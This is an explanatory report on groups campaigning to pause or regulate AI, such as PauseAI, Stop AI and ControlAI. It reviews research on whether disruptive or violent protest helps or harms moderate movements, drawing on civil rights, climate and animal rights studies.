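# How extremist labels, repression and radical protest affect AI safety advocacy

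## The groups that oppose or want to slow AI

AI safety advocacy is organised work to win laws, company commitments or public support for reducing severe risks from artificial intelligence. Its supporters worry most that people could lose control of systems more capable than themselves, and that this might lead to human extinction. Theorists had argued about that possibility for years before it became a public cause in 2023. Morgan (2026), in the magazine UnHerd, recounts how quickly this happened. In March 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders and experts signed an open letter asking companies to pause AI development. In May, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the technology, and weeks later the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind acknowledged that the extinction risk was on a par with pandemics and nuclear war.

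By the end of 2026, the people who oppose AI or want to slow it are a much larger and more varied group than before. Most of them lobby, publish, petition or march. A few block office doors, and a handful of individuals have turned to violence. Advocates disagree about whether the lawbreakers help or hurt everyone else. Outsiders often can't tell the groups apart, which is a large part of the problem.

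### Who they are and what they want

Research and lobbying organisations are the most conventional part of the opposition. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 extinction statement, does research, advocacy and what it calls field-building. Its *Field Building Projects* describes this as workshops, fellowships and courses for researchers. The Future of Life Institute wrote the open letter of March 2023 and now funds other groups. One of its founders also helped set up the Pro-Human AI Coalition, in which more than 50 organisations across four continents coordinate policy work and develop campaign messages. The coalition's stated aim of AI that is "safe, democratized, and fair" is broad and commits its members to rather little.

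ControlAI wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI, meaning systems that surpass human abilities, and makes that case in *Superintelligent AI*, the front page of its website. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* (November 2025) reports that the group began in 2023 as an offshoot of an AI startup and holds no demonstrations. Instead, it buys advertising (it once flew a blimp over an international AI summit) and lobbies British legislators one by one to sign a statement on extinction risk. According to a December 2025 Guardian headline that ControlAI links to, "scores" of parliamentarians have joined the call for regulation.

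PauseAI is the largest of the protest groups that focus on extinction. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) names the Future of Life Institute as its largest single funder. The fullest account of the group is *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (da Rui and Fournes, 2026), a mid-2026 appeal for donations co-written by Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive. PauseAI wants a pause on developing advanced general-purpose AI, eventually secured by a binding international treaty. Its tactics are emails to representatives, volunteer training, conferences and marches. The appeal reports national groups in more than 15 countries, thousands of supporters and volunteers, and total spending of under $600,000 in three years. PauseAI US is a separate body led by Holly Elmore. It asks for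 federal and state safeguards on the most advanced systems as well as the treaty, and seeks volunteers who can spend five to ten hours a week running a local group.

British protests over AI have grown quickly, though even the march in November 2026 was small for London. Two people attended the first PauseAI protest in Britain, in 2023, and about 300 joined a London march in February 2026. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported that tens of thousands signed up to the British campaign within days in September. *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* (CiudadCCS) estimates that about 1,000 people marched through London on 21 November to demand a pause, and *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) credits PauseAI with drawing them.

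Stop AI is smaller and more confrontational. Two people active in PauseAI founded it in 2024 after PauseAI refused to let them break the law. They wanted a permanent international ban on superintelligence and on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people at most mental tasks. Members have blocked the entrances of AI company offices and chained doors shut. Its known actions each involve a few people, and Goldman found five co-leaders running the group in April 2026. According to Morgan, its organisers worried that talk of doom makes people shut down, so they have since added surveillance, autonomous weapons and job losses to their message.

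Local campaigns against data centers, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs, have no central organization and mostly take no position on superintelligence. Residents want a particular project stopped, moved or made to cover its own costs, usually because of the water and power it would use, and they pursue this through planning meetings, councils and courts. Their strength comes from the number of separate local campaigns. Transformer cites a report by the monitoring project Data Center Watch that found a "sharp escalation" of this activism in the second quarter of 2025 and increasing coordination among local activists.

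Workers and artists object to AI for other reasons. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* (2026) describes artists organising over copyright, jobs and creative control. Some use software that alters their pictures to spoil them as AI training material. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that one such tool was downloaded 250,000 times within five days of its release. Unions represent many more people. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as did ControlAI and PauseAI. The teachers' federation alone has well over a million members, though they did not join it to oppose AI.

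As that list of signatories suggests, the strands overlap. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) covered a walkout on 20 October across 50 American cities and college campuses. It was organised by Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders had launched in August to press for federal AI laws. In San Francisco, about two dozen people stood outside OpenAI to demand a freeze on AI development, some with signs about water and data centers. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists among its partners a nurses' union, the environmental group Food & Water Watch, and Stop the AI Race, which protests at AI companies. Pull the Plug, in Britain, has a similar mixture. Its *Let People Control AI* presents it as a non-violent movement for democratic oversight, with complaints that range from copyright to surveillance. Murden's *Hundreds march against the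 machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (2026) reported that hundreds joined the group's London march on 5 December 2026.

### Large demands and lawful means

These groups differ both in what they ask for and in what they are willing to do to get it. Ranking them from mild to extreme would conflate the two, because the groups that ask for more are not consistently willing to do more.

PauseAI is the clearest case of a group that pursues an enormous demand by lawful means. It wants a treaty to halt the most advanced AI development, which would stop the central projects of some of the richest companies in the world. Its code of conduct forbids violence and, as Morgan reports, requires members to obey the law. Food & Water Watch uses an even more conventional method for an equally large demand. In *Congress*, it collects names for a petition supporting the Ban Artificial Superintelligence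 Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Other activists have broken rules over something much narrower than a worldwide ban. In the summer of 2025, two activists from Extinction Rebellion, a climate group known for civil disobedience, sprayed chalk slogans on the windows of Meta's New York office to protest the company's AI expansion.

| | Works within the law | Breaks rules or laws |
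|---|---|---|
| Wants the most advanced AI paused or banned | ControlAI, PauseAI, Food & Water Watch's petition | Stop AI |
| Wants narrower limits on AI or its infrastructure | Unions, most artists' campaigns, most data center campaigns, Pull the Plug | Extinction Rebellion activists at Meta |

In this report, a moderate group is one that uses lawful, conventional methods, however large its demands. PauseAI is therefore moderate, though some readers may think a global pause is a wild idea. Research on protest has to separate methods from demands because people can react quite differently to a blocked doorway than to a proposal they consider unrealistic.

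The radical flank is the part of a movement whose tactics or demands go well beyond those of its moderate groups. Stop AI is the obvious example because of its blockades of OpenAI, which were disruptive protest, meaning nonviolent action that breaks rules or interrupts normal activity. PauseAI's leaders, Da Rui and Fournes, draw the boundary differently. They borrow a scheme from the movement strategist Bill Moyer in which a "Rebel" forces an issue onto the agenda through defiance, and they assign that role to groups that build on general hostility to AI. They also write that a movement needs radical activists, though they will not ally with anyone whose tactics undermine their longer-term aims.

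Framing is presenting an event or group so that some features and judgments stand out over others. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal ran a story that Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'* (2026) quotes at length. The reporters wrote about young people in the San Francisco area who had left careers for "think tanks, nonprofits and street protest groups". A headline about hard-liners and war makes the think-tank staff look like recruits, though such a story could as easily present them as policy analysts.

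Scholars of protest use the word "repression" more broadly than most people do, and it need not imply that the authorities acted wrongly. Hard repression is the control of protest by force or legal coercion. Police used it in February 2025 when they arrested three Stop AI protesters for blocking OpenAI's doors. Soft repression uses ridicule, stigma or silencing instead of force. Da Rui and Fournes, for example, accuse parts of the industry of portraying residents who oppose data centers as saboteurs or foreign plants. They are an interested party, but if they are right, the companies are trying to discredit these residents without having to answer them.

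### The dispute over the name "anti-AI"

Journalists often call all of these people "anti-AI", and PauseAI objects. When Transformer published its guide, a commenter from the group replied that PauseAI "is not anti-AI" and works for AI regulation and safety. The commenter quoted PauseAI's FAQ, which says that most members consider themselves techno-optimists and many help to develop AI. Another supporter said the accurate term was "anti-AGI" and blamed big tech lobbyists for spreading "anti-AI". Transformer's editors added a note clarifying that the groups do not all oppose every form of AI. Five months later, Fortune still called PauseAI and Stop AI "the anti-AI groups" in its headline on Goldman's article.

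Da Rui and Fournes list a reputation for opposing technology as one way their movement could fail, and they think such a reputation would be slow to undo. Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who studies anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that it is easy to conflate people who want regulation or a pause with people who want to violently destroy technology. Using one name for both groups makes them easier to confuse.

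Still, some people choose the "anti-AI" label themselves. Da Rui and Fournes describe the London march of February 2026 as the largest AI safety protest up to then, and say that groups concerned with present-day harms helped to organise it. Morgan previewed what appears to be the same march, hosted by Pull the Plug and billed as Britain's "first-ever anti-AI march". PauseAI's members also have mixed motives. A founding director of its Australian branch, commenting beneath da Rui and Fournes's post, estimated that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other grievances over AI, and called the danger of becoming an anti-AI vehicle "a real one".

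Researchers also sometimes group together people with different objections to AI. Zhang and colleagues classified Reddit communities by whether their posts repeatedly opposed AI, which put AIDangers in the same category as Ai_art_is_not_art. That grouping is reasonable for a study of online hostility, but it would be a poor way to find out who supports an AI treaty.

### What "prospects" can mean

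People who ask whether radicals damage a movement's prospects may mean any of at least six outcomes: public concern, support for a policy, support for an organisation, recruitment and funding, access to policymakers, and laws passed. A movement can do well on some of these and badly on others.

Concern about AI is easier to find than support for a particular policy or organisation. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, points to large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia who think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but adds that the issue is not yet extremely important to them. A worried person may have no opinion on a treaty, and someone who wants a treaty may dislike the people marching for it. Surveys therefore need to ask about support for a policy and support for an organisation separately.

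In 2026, grassroots groups gained recruits but remained short of money. Da Rui and Fournes warned that PauseAI's money would run out in October. Sign-ups surged in Britain in September, but joining a mailing list doesn't fund an organiser's salary. In late November, Gates (2026) still described grassroots groups as very underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*. Gates was making an appeal and has worked in the field, so may overstate the shortage.

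Advocates can gain access to policymakers without persuading them to act. PauseAI held a conference at the European Parliament in February 2026, and eight members attended. One of them, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with the group's position and asked for more public support. Da Rui and Fournes base their whole strategy on that answer, because they think politicians who already agree will move only when enough voters visibly care. Getting a law passed is the hardest step. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported in September that legislators in both the United States and Britain had bills to ban superintelligent AI. A bill shows that at least one legislator is receptive, but the American one has not become law.

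A radical flank effect is the change in a moderate group's support or influence that a radical flank causes. It is positive if the moderates gain and negative if they lose, and a single event can increase support while reducing influence, or the reverse. After the attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026, Elmore arrived in Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and reporters asked her about the attacker. She told Goldman that she went back and forth between work she was proud of and being "really smeared" by the association. A co-leader of Stop AI said that some members had become anxious, but that nonviolent organising now mattered more because it gave people an alternative to violence. The groups therefore received both attention and suspicion that week, and at least one organiser had a stronger reason to recruit, but two activists'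 impressions are not enough to establish which effect was largest.

A rise in membership after a protest doesn't by itself show that the protest caused it. Foot attributes September's surge in Britain to news stories about AI agents hacking companies and to warnings of a 10 per cent chance of human extinction by the end of the decade, neither of which depended on protesters blocking doors.

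## How disruptive protest affects moderate groups and their cause

The study of radical flanks began with a 1984 article on the funding of the civil rights movement, in which the sociologist Herbert Haines introduced the term "radical flank effect". He argued that the militant black organisations of the 1960s had helped the older civil rights groups. Many Americans believed that the militants had hurt these groups by provoking a white backlash. Haines developed his case in a book, *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*.

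Haines tracked the income that seven civil rights organisations received from individuals, churches, unions, foundations, companies and government between 1952 and 1970. Outside income generally grew from 1957 for moderate groups such as the National Urban League and the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP). The movement's total rose sharply in the 1960s, but the two most radical groups, the Congress of Racial Equality and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, took in less after 1965. Haines concluded that white donors had responded to the radicals by funding the moderates. He thought radical pressure had also helped bring about the civil rights laws of 1964 and 1965, because Congress passed them during a racial crisis and they met demands that moderate groups had been making for years.

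The income data behind Haines's argument is poor. The political scientist Mary Nell Morgan noted in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (1990) that 46 per cent of it is estimated or missing. She also questioned his choice of organisations, because he credits the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers with making moderates more acceptable but has no income figures for either.

Better financial records would still not show whether the radicals caused the moderates' income to grow. Haines treated any growth in the moderates' outside income as a benefit from the radicals, but donations might have grown because civil rights had become a much bigger political issue. Some donors may also have moved their money from the radical groups to the NAACP, which would help the NAACP without increasing the movement's total funding. The influence can also run the other way. Simpson, Willer and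 Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, point out that a group may turn to radical tactics because a moderate rival is already winning the public's attention and support.

### Contrast and association

Radicals can improve a moderate group's reputation by contrast or damage it by association. People who have just heard about a road blockade may find a petition, and the group behind it, more reasonable than they otherwise would. But they may also see the radicals and moderates as a single movement and blame the moderates for what the radicals did. Psychologists usually call this second effect assimilation.

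Both can happen at once, in different people, so the overall effect depends on how many people can tell the groups apart. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a share *p* of the audience can tell them apart, and that after a blockade these people give the moderates 3 more points of support. Everyone else lumps the groups together and takes 5 points away. The average change is then

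3*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 8*p* − 5,

which is positive only if *p* is above 0.625. If 80 per cent of the audience can tell the groups apart, the moderates gain 1.4 points on average. If only half can, they lose 1 point.

More generally, if the gain is *g* and the loss is *l*, the moderates break even when *p* equals *l*/(*g* + *l*). They need half the audience to recognise the difference if the gain and loss are equal, and 80 per cent if the loss is four times the gain.

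In practice, *g* and *l* would change with the tactics. A more shocking protest might make the moderates look better to people who know the difference between the groups and worse to those who don't. The share *p* can also change, because moderates can publicly distance themselves from the radicals and their opponents can insist that the groups are the same. The model leaves out people who have never heard of the moderate group, who may be most of the public when a movement is young. The model is useful mainly for showing what a study needs to measure. Carefully explaining both groups to participants before an experiment starts pushes *p* close to 1.

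### Experiments on support for moderate groups

Simpson and colleagues ran two online experiments in which each participant read about two groups in the same movement. The researchers randomly gave the first group either radical or moderate tactics, and either radical or moderate demands. Everyone read the same description of the second group, which was moderate, so any systematic difference in its ratings came from what people had read about the first.

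The first experiment had 1,116 participants and used invented animal rights groups. In the radical version, activists blocked traffic and office entrances, threw blood and entrails over streets and delivery trucks, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers or meat producers. In the moderate version, they held marches and teach-ins. Support for the second group averaged 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the radical version and 5.01 in the moderate version.

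The second experiment was about the climate movement and had 1,656 participants and an analysis plan registered in advance. This time the radicals damaged the property of fossil fuel companies and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Support for the moderate group was 73.15 out of 100 when the first group was radical and 69.31 when it was peaceful. Participants were also more willing to attend the moderate group's events or sign its petitions (53.13 against 48.88).

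In both experiments, support for the moderate group rose by about 0.14 standard deviations. That is a real but small change, which would move a person from the middle of the comparison group to about its 56th percentile. The radical groups lost more support than the moderate groups gained. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics cut support for the group using them from 3.94 to 2.99.

Simpson and colleagues attribute the moderates' gain to contrast. Participants who read about radical tactics rated the moderate group's own tactics as less radical, identified with the group more, and supported it more. The researchers measured identification and support but did not manipulate them separately, so it is uncertain whether identification led to support or the reverse.

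Radical demands, by contrast, had no detectable overall effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment, although in the first they reduced support for the radicals themselves from 4.46 to 2.53. Simpson and colleagues suspect that outsiders judge a group more by its actions than by its mission statement.

The benefit to moderates may depend on what the radicals demand. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics raised support for the moderates by 0.42 points when the radicals' demands were modest, but by only 0.05 when the radicals also wanted to end all human use of animals. In the climate experiment, the gains were 5.1 points with modest demands and 2.6 with extreme ones. Neither difference was statistically significant, so both could be due to chance. Still, radical groups usually combine extreme tactics with extreme demands, and the evidence that this combination helps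 moderates is weaker than the average results suggest.

The design also encouraged participants to contrast the two groups, as the researchers acknowledge, because they read about one right after the other and answered comprehension questions about each. Few people follow the news that way. Someone who hears about a blockade in March and a moderate group in June may remember only that climate activists block roads. There was also slight evidence in the second experiment that radical tactics hurt the moderate group by association. Once the researchers accounted for how popular participants thought the moderate group was with other people, the remaining effect of radical tactics on support for it was negative.

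Later experiments have given mixed results. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) used fictitious newspaper articles about local environmental campaigns that described a moderate group alongside either violent or peaceful activists. Among 485 British participants, the moderates had more support when the other activists were violent. Among 455 American participants, the overall gain was not significant, according to Faunalytics' *The Influence Of Radical Flanks On Social Movement Support*, and the main change was that the radicals lost support when readers could compare them with moderates. The American article also mentioned that the two groups had once been united, which may have made it harder to see them as separate. Both samples were small. With about 160 people in each condition, the British study could reliably detect only effects about twice as large as those Simpson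 and colleagues found.

A much larger French experiment found no benefit for moderates. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement and Climate Mitigation Policies* describes a preregistered study of 8,001 people representative of the French population. Participants read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, and the researchers compared them with a control group. Reading about the extreme tactics did not raise support for a more moderate climate group. If the researchers divided the sample evenly, each condition had about 1,600 people, more than enough to detect a gain of 0.14 standard deviations.

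In Germany, *Worth the Risk?* (Joly, Wagner and Carstens, 2025) isolated the effect of blocking traffic. Its 1,698 participants read about the same climate protest beside the transport ministry in Berlin, held either in a park or on the street, where it blocked traffic. A third version added a driver attacking the protesters. Approval of the action was 8.0 on an 11-point scale for the park and 5.9 for the blocked street. Feelings towards Fridays for Future, a more moderate climate group, did not change measurably. The sample came from social media and an email list and leaned male and left-wing, though the pattern was similar among the groups it under-represented. With fewer than 600 people in each condition, the study could also have missed an effect as small as 0.14 standard deviations.

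In one of the German memory checks, 23 per cent of the people who read about the protest in the park later said that the activists had blocked a street. Years of news about climate blockades had apparently led them to associate climate protest with disruption, so they remembered a lawful-looking protest as a disruptive one.

A systematic review by Chamberlain and Madsen (2025), summarised in the University of Hamburg's *How (radical) protest affects publics*, concludes that radical groups usually either strengthen or weaken moderate ones. Which effect they have depends heavily on their tactics, and violence makes them more likely to weaken moderates. The French and German results suggest that radical groups may leave moderates unaffected more often than the review implies. Null results are harder to publish in many fields, so a review of published work can miss them.

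### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

The best-known evidence from a real campaign comes from Social Change Lab, a British research group that studies protest. Just Stop Oil, a climate group known for disruptive stunts, told the researchers in advance that it would block the M25, the motorway around London, from 7 to 11 November 2022, so they could commission a survey beforehand. The polling company YouGov questioned 1,741 people on 4 November and reached 1,415 of them again between 14 and 21 November. The moderate group in the survey was Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental organisation.

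The share of people who said they supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. That increase alone is weak evidence that the protests raised support, because the United Nations climate summit COP27 opened on 6 November and was heavily covered in the news during the same fortnight, and the study had no comparison group of people who had missed the protests. The researchers instead tested whether increased awareness of Just Stop Oil went with warmer views of Friends of the Earth. Each additional point of awareness went with 0.14 points more identification with Friends of the Earth and 0.09 points more support.

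Those coefficients are statistically solid but describe a very small change. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by only 0.21 points, from 2.71 to 2.92. Multiplying that by 0.09 gives a gain of about 0.02 points in average support for Friends of the Earth, roughly a third of the 0.06-point rise the survey recorded. So even if the whole link is causal, something else accounts for most of the increase. Some of the link may not be causal, because people who followed the news closely that fortnight would have heard more about both Just Stop Oil and climate change generally.

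Social Change Lab responds to this objection that awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with support for Friends of the Earth but not with support for climate policies. If general climate news were responsible, one would expect both kinds of support to rise. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since news about a summit could improve the image of environmental organisations without changing anyone's view of oil licences. Asking people about both groups together in the first survey may also have contributed, since it invited the comparison that the researchers wanted to study.

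Support for climate policies rose overall, but people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil did not become more supportive of these policies, and the estimate was slightly negative (−0.05, with a standard error of 0.04). There were also signs of polarisation. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil tended to go with less support for climate policy among people who already felt little connection to Friends of the Earth, and with more support among its sympathisers. This pattern was clear when the researchers compared people's overall levels of awareness, but not when they looked at changes over the fortnight.

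*Disruptive Activism and Environmental Policy Support* (Streyczek, 2025) studied 29 protests by Last Generation, a German group whose members glued themselves to roads, and found no detectable effect on worry about the climate or support for the Green Party. It compared survey answers from just before and just after the protests, with areas without protests as a control group. Both worry and Green Party support had already increased a day or two before the activists appeared. Some outside event, probably in the news, seems to have moved local opinion and encouraged activists to protest at the same time. A simple before-and-after comparison could have wrongly attributed this change to the protests. The study's estimates are imprecise, and for Green Party support they are compatible with anything from a loss of about 5 percentage points to a gain of about 7.

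### The activist's dilemma

A blockade may help a moderate group while making the protesters who carry it out less popular. Two of the researchers behind the Simpson experiments had already documented the second effect. In *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) ran six experiments, with 3,399 participants in total according to the psychology website Psyciencia. The experiments covered causes on the left and the right, and tactics such as blocking highways and vandalising property. In all six, people supported a movement less when it used more extreme tactics, and in five they also became less supportive of its central cause.

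Observers withdrew support because they considered the extreme actions immoral, and so felt less emotional connection to the activists and identified with them less. Sympathisers reacted this way too. Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Willer teaches, reports that conservatives became less supportive of anti-abortion activists who blocked a clinic entrance, and liberals became less supportive of anti-Trump protesters who blocked cars heading to a campaign event.

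Disruptive protest can reduce public support, but it also attracts attention and puts pressure on institutions, which mild protest often fails to do. Activists seem to underestimate the loss of support. In a pilot survey of 121 activists, all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics, and respondents generally expected such tactics to increase public support. The survey was exploratory and respondents had applied to take part, so they may not represent activists in general.

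Participants in these experiments judged a movement by the tactics of the protesters presented to them. They did not judge a separate moderate organisation, so the results do not show that radicals damage moderates, although they are sometimes cited as evidence of this. The results are compatible with those of Simpson and colleagues, who also found that the radicals lost support. Together, the studies suggest that when people can distinguish the groups, the one that breaks the rules suffers most of the damage.

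James Ozden, who has argued for the value of disruptive protest, raises a different objection in a critique titled *Feinberg et al., 2020*. In an experiment, every participant reads about a protest, whether it is mild or extreme. Outside the laboratory, a quiet march may reach almost nobody, while a blockade gets wide news coverage. Ozden argues that the blockade may therefore persuade more people in total, even if it persuades a smaller share of those who hear about it.

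This works only if the blockade makes the average person who hears about it more supportive than they would be with no protest. As a hypothetical example, suppose a march wins over 2 in every 100 people who hear about it and reaches 10,000, while a blockade wins over 1 in 100 and reaches a million. The march gains 200 supporters and the blockade gains 10,000. But if the blockade instead loses 1 supporter for every 100 people who hear about it, its larger audience increases the damage. Researchers can't distinguish these two cases by comparing extreme protest only with mild protest. They also need a control group that reads about no protest.

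In the French experiment, which had a control group, people who read about extreme tactics were less supportive of the activists and less inclined to join the movement themselves. They were also less favourable to climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. More extreme actions caused larger drops. One of the tested tactics, occupying an office building, is close to what Stop AI has done at OpenAI.

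Other studies found that people judged the cause separately from the activists. In the German experiment, blocking the street lowered approval of the action by about two points but left support for the protesters' demands unchanged. Jarren Nylund, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, and his colleagues found something similar in two experiments, with 178 Australian students and 511 British adults. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports that participants read about either a peaceful rally or activists who blockaded and spray-painted a building. The blockade reduced support for the activists in both experiments. Among the British adults, it also increased concern about climate change and the intention to act on it, and the researchers found no loss of support for the wider movement or its cause.

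Nylund suggests that climate change is so widely recognised that irritation with protesters doesn't change people's views on it. If so, such irritation would be more likely to harm a less familiar cause. The study compared the blockade with a peaceful rally, so it doesn't show whether the blockade did better than no protest at all. It also made no difference whether the activists targeted a fossil fuel company or a shopping centre, which is surprising given how much thought activists put into choosing targets.

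Who is protesting may matter more. De Kleer, De Vries and van Teutem (2025), in *Public Support for Pro-environment and Environment-Critical Movements*, asked 2,528 Dutch people about protests by either climate activists or farmers opposed to environmental rules. Disruption generally reduced support for both, but people supported the farmers more than the climate activists when both did the same thing. How much support a group loses by blocking a road depends partly on how people already felt about the group.

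### Concern about an issue and support for a policy

The University of Copenhagen's *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (2025) describes a study by the political scientist Clara Vandeweerdt in which participants read about a disruptive protest, either a motorway blockade in Denmark or the interruption of a televised snooker match in Britain. They became 10 to 19 per cent more likely to name climate change as a major problem than a control group that read about no protest. Their concern about climate change and their willingness to act did not change. There was a small backlash against the specific policy the activists wanted. In Denmark, where the activists opposed new motorways, people who read about the protest became more favourable to building them.

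In 2026 Vandeweerdt and a collaborator published preliminary results from a larger British test in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*. The test used real news stories rather than one or two selected protests. The team collected every mainstream news article on disruptive environmental protest over two years and drew 100 at random, giving articles with more readers a higher chance of selection. They compared 2,573 people who had each read one article with 649 who had read none.

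Readers were more likely to name the environment among the country's top problems, by 13 per cent from a baseline of 13 per cent. Support for three environmental policies rose by 3 per cent from 47 per cent, while the share who called themselves environmentalists fell by 5 per cent from 54 per cent. These changes are reported as percentages but are probably percentage points, since the sample was far too small to detect a proportional rise of 3 per cent. Concern about climate change and intentions to act did not measurably change.

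The policy result may differ from the Danish one because the two studies asked different questions. The 2026 study asked about broad measures, such as ending sales of new petrol and diesel vehicles by 2035, rather than specifically about what the protesters in each article had demanded. People may become more willing to support action on an issue while turning against the particular proposal they associate with the activists. If so, protest would be a greater risk to an advocacy group whose central proposal is the same as the protesters' than to a group with a different proposal.

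Vandeweerdt and her co-author lean towards calling the activism beneficial overall, because they think policy support matters more than whether people call themselves environmentalists. Of the twelve colleagues they asked, six leaned the same way, one disagreed and five thought it too uncertain to call. The drop in environmentalist identity could matter to organisations that need members, since people who identify with a cause are more likely to act on it. But the authors suggest that people who say "I'm not an environmentalist" after reading an article about Just Stop Oil may just mean "I'm not like them".

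Mannoni (2026), in *Mona Lisa is not smiling anymore*, found that reading about a protest at a work of art had almost no effect on support for the environmental cause. In August and September 2024 she surveyed 1,004 Italians and gave some of them a real news report about activists targeting the Mona Lisa. The rest read nothing about protest. She measured concern about the environment, voting intentions and political engagement, then offered each participant a one-euro bonus to keep or give to Legambiente, WWF or Greenpeace. Respondents broadly disapproved of the tactic, but reading about it made no significant difference to their environmental attitudes, voting intentions or donations.

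The donation test comes closest to Haines's question of whether people give moderate groups real money after hearing about radicals, although one euro is a small sacrifice. The experiment could reliably detect only effects of around 10 per cent or more, so it gives good grounds to doubt a large backlash but could easily have missed changes as small as those in the British study. Most Italians had also heard about such protests many times before, so one more article might change little even if earlier coverage had done damage.

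The table shows which outcomes each study measured. "Disruptive group" means the activists who used the more extreme tactics, or approval of their actions. A dash marks an outcome outside the study's main results.

| Study | Compared with | Disruptive group | Moderate group | Concern or priority | Policy or cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues | A peaceful group | Down | Up | – | No change |
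| Dasch and colleagues | Peaceful groups for moderates, violent groups for radicals | Down in one of two | Up in one of two | – | – |
| Social Change Lab | The same people before the protests | – | Up with awareness | – | No link with awareness |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | A control group | Down | No gain | – | Down |
| Joly and colleagues | The same protest without a blockade | Down | No change | – | No change |
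| Feinberg and colleagues | Milder protest | Down | – | – | Down in five of six |
| Nylund and colleagues | A peaceful rally | Down | – | Up in one experiment | No loss |
| Vandeweerdt's 2025 study, University of Copenhagen | No article | – | – | Priority up, concern unchanged | Protesters' own demand down |
| Vandeweerdt, 2026 study | No article | – | – | Priority up, concern unchanged | Up |
| Mannoni | No article | – | No change in donations | No change | No change |

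### How long the effects last

Nearly all of these results come from experiments that measured people's opinions minutes after they read an article, so they cannot show whether a gain or loss lasted even a day. The Just Stop Oil survey had the longest follow-up, but it re-interviewed people only ten to fifteen days after the first interview. Haines covered nearly two decades but had no way to separate the radicals' influence from everything else that happened in that period.

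Contrast and association may fade at different speeds. Contrast requires people to have the radicals and the moderates in mind together, while association requires only a vague memory that "those activists" did something objectionable. Simpson and colleagues think a longer gap between hearing about the two groups could produce more association, and they recommend experiments that vary the gap. If they are right, short studies will tend to make radical flanks look more helpful to moderates than they are. Support for this idea is still mostly theoretical.

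Repetition could change the results in either direction. Vandeweerdt and her co-author suggest that the effect of one article may add to the effects of others or fade before it can. A movement that blocks roads every week might steadily make its issue seem more important to the public, or people might stop paying attention to the issue and only be annoyed. Experiments that show each person one article can't distinguish these possibilities.

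Protest can also work in ways other than changing public opinion. Young and Thomas-Walters (2024), in *What the climate movement's debate about disruption gets wrong*, argue that researchers and commentators pay too much attention to how the public reacts and too little to whether a tactic disrupts the people who make the decisions. A company could easily ignore a popular march but give in to an unpopular blockade that costs it money. For groups that want a law or a treaty, however, the decision-makers are mostly politicians who have to be re-elected, so the pressure they feel depends a good deal on what voters think.

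## What violence does to a movement, and the violence over AI so far

The experiments on disruptive protest are a poor guide to what happens after a firebombing. Politicians can't ignore one, though they can often wait out a road blockade. Even in the experiments that included stone-throwing, participants read a few lines about it and had nothing to fear from it. Most evidence on real violence comes from riots, armed uprisings and terrorism, and researchers disagree about whether violence ever helps the movement behind it.

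Violence may drive away sympathisers, as milder tactics did in the protest experiments. Others may still agree with the cause but stay at home, because a march now seems dangerous or because they don't want their employer to see them there. Violence also gives the authorities a reason, or an excuse, to treat the whole movement as a threat.

Violence could help a movement by drawing attention and by giving its peaceful groups more bargaining power. Reporters who would ignore a petition will cover a riot. A government facing a violent group and a peaceful one with similar aims may deal with the peaceful one because it looks like the safer partner. A single riot could plausibly have both effects, so a study's findings depend a good deal on which outcome it measures.

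### Riots, headlines and votes

The best-known study of violence and voting is *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020), which covers black-led protest in the United States between 1960 and 1972. It compares the timing and location of protests with news coverage, speeches in Congress, opinion polls and county election results. It separates protests where the protesters started the violence from those where they stayed peaceful, even if the police or vigilantes attacked them.

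The Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 per cent in counties near nonviolent protests. The Democrats were by then the party more closely aligned with civil rights. Violent protests had the opposite effect, probably moving between 1.5 and 7.9 per cent of white voters towards the Republicans in 1968. Wasow thinks this shift was enough to decide the election. Richard Nixon won the popular vote by less than one percentage point, so even the lower figure would matter.

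Wasow used rainfall to test whether the riots themselves moved white voters to the right, because white voters in the riot areas might have been moving that way anyway. Many of the 1968 riots followed the murder of Martin Luther King in April, and rain kept people off the streets in some places. Rain in April should not affect how people vote in November except by preventing a riot, so the wet places serve as a comparison group for the dry ones.

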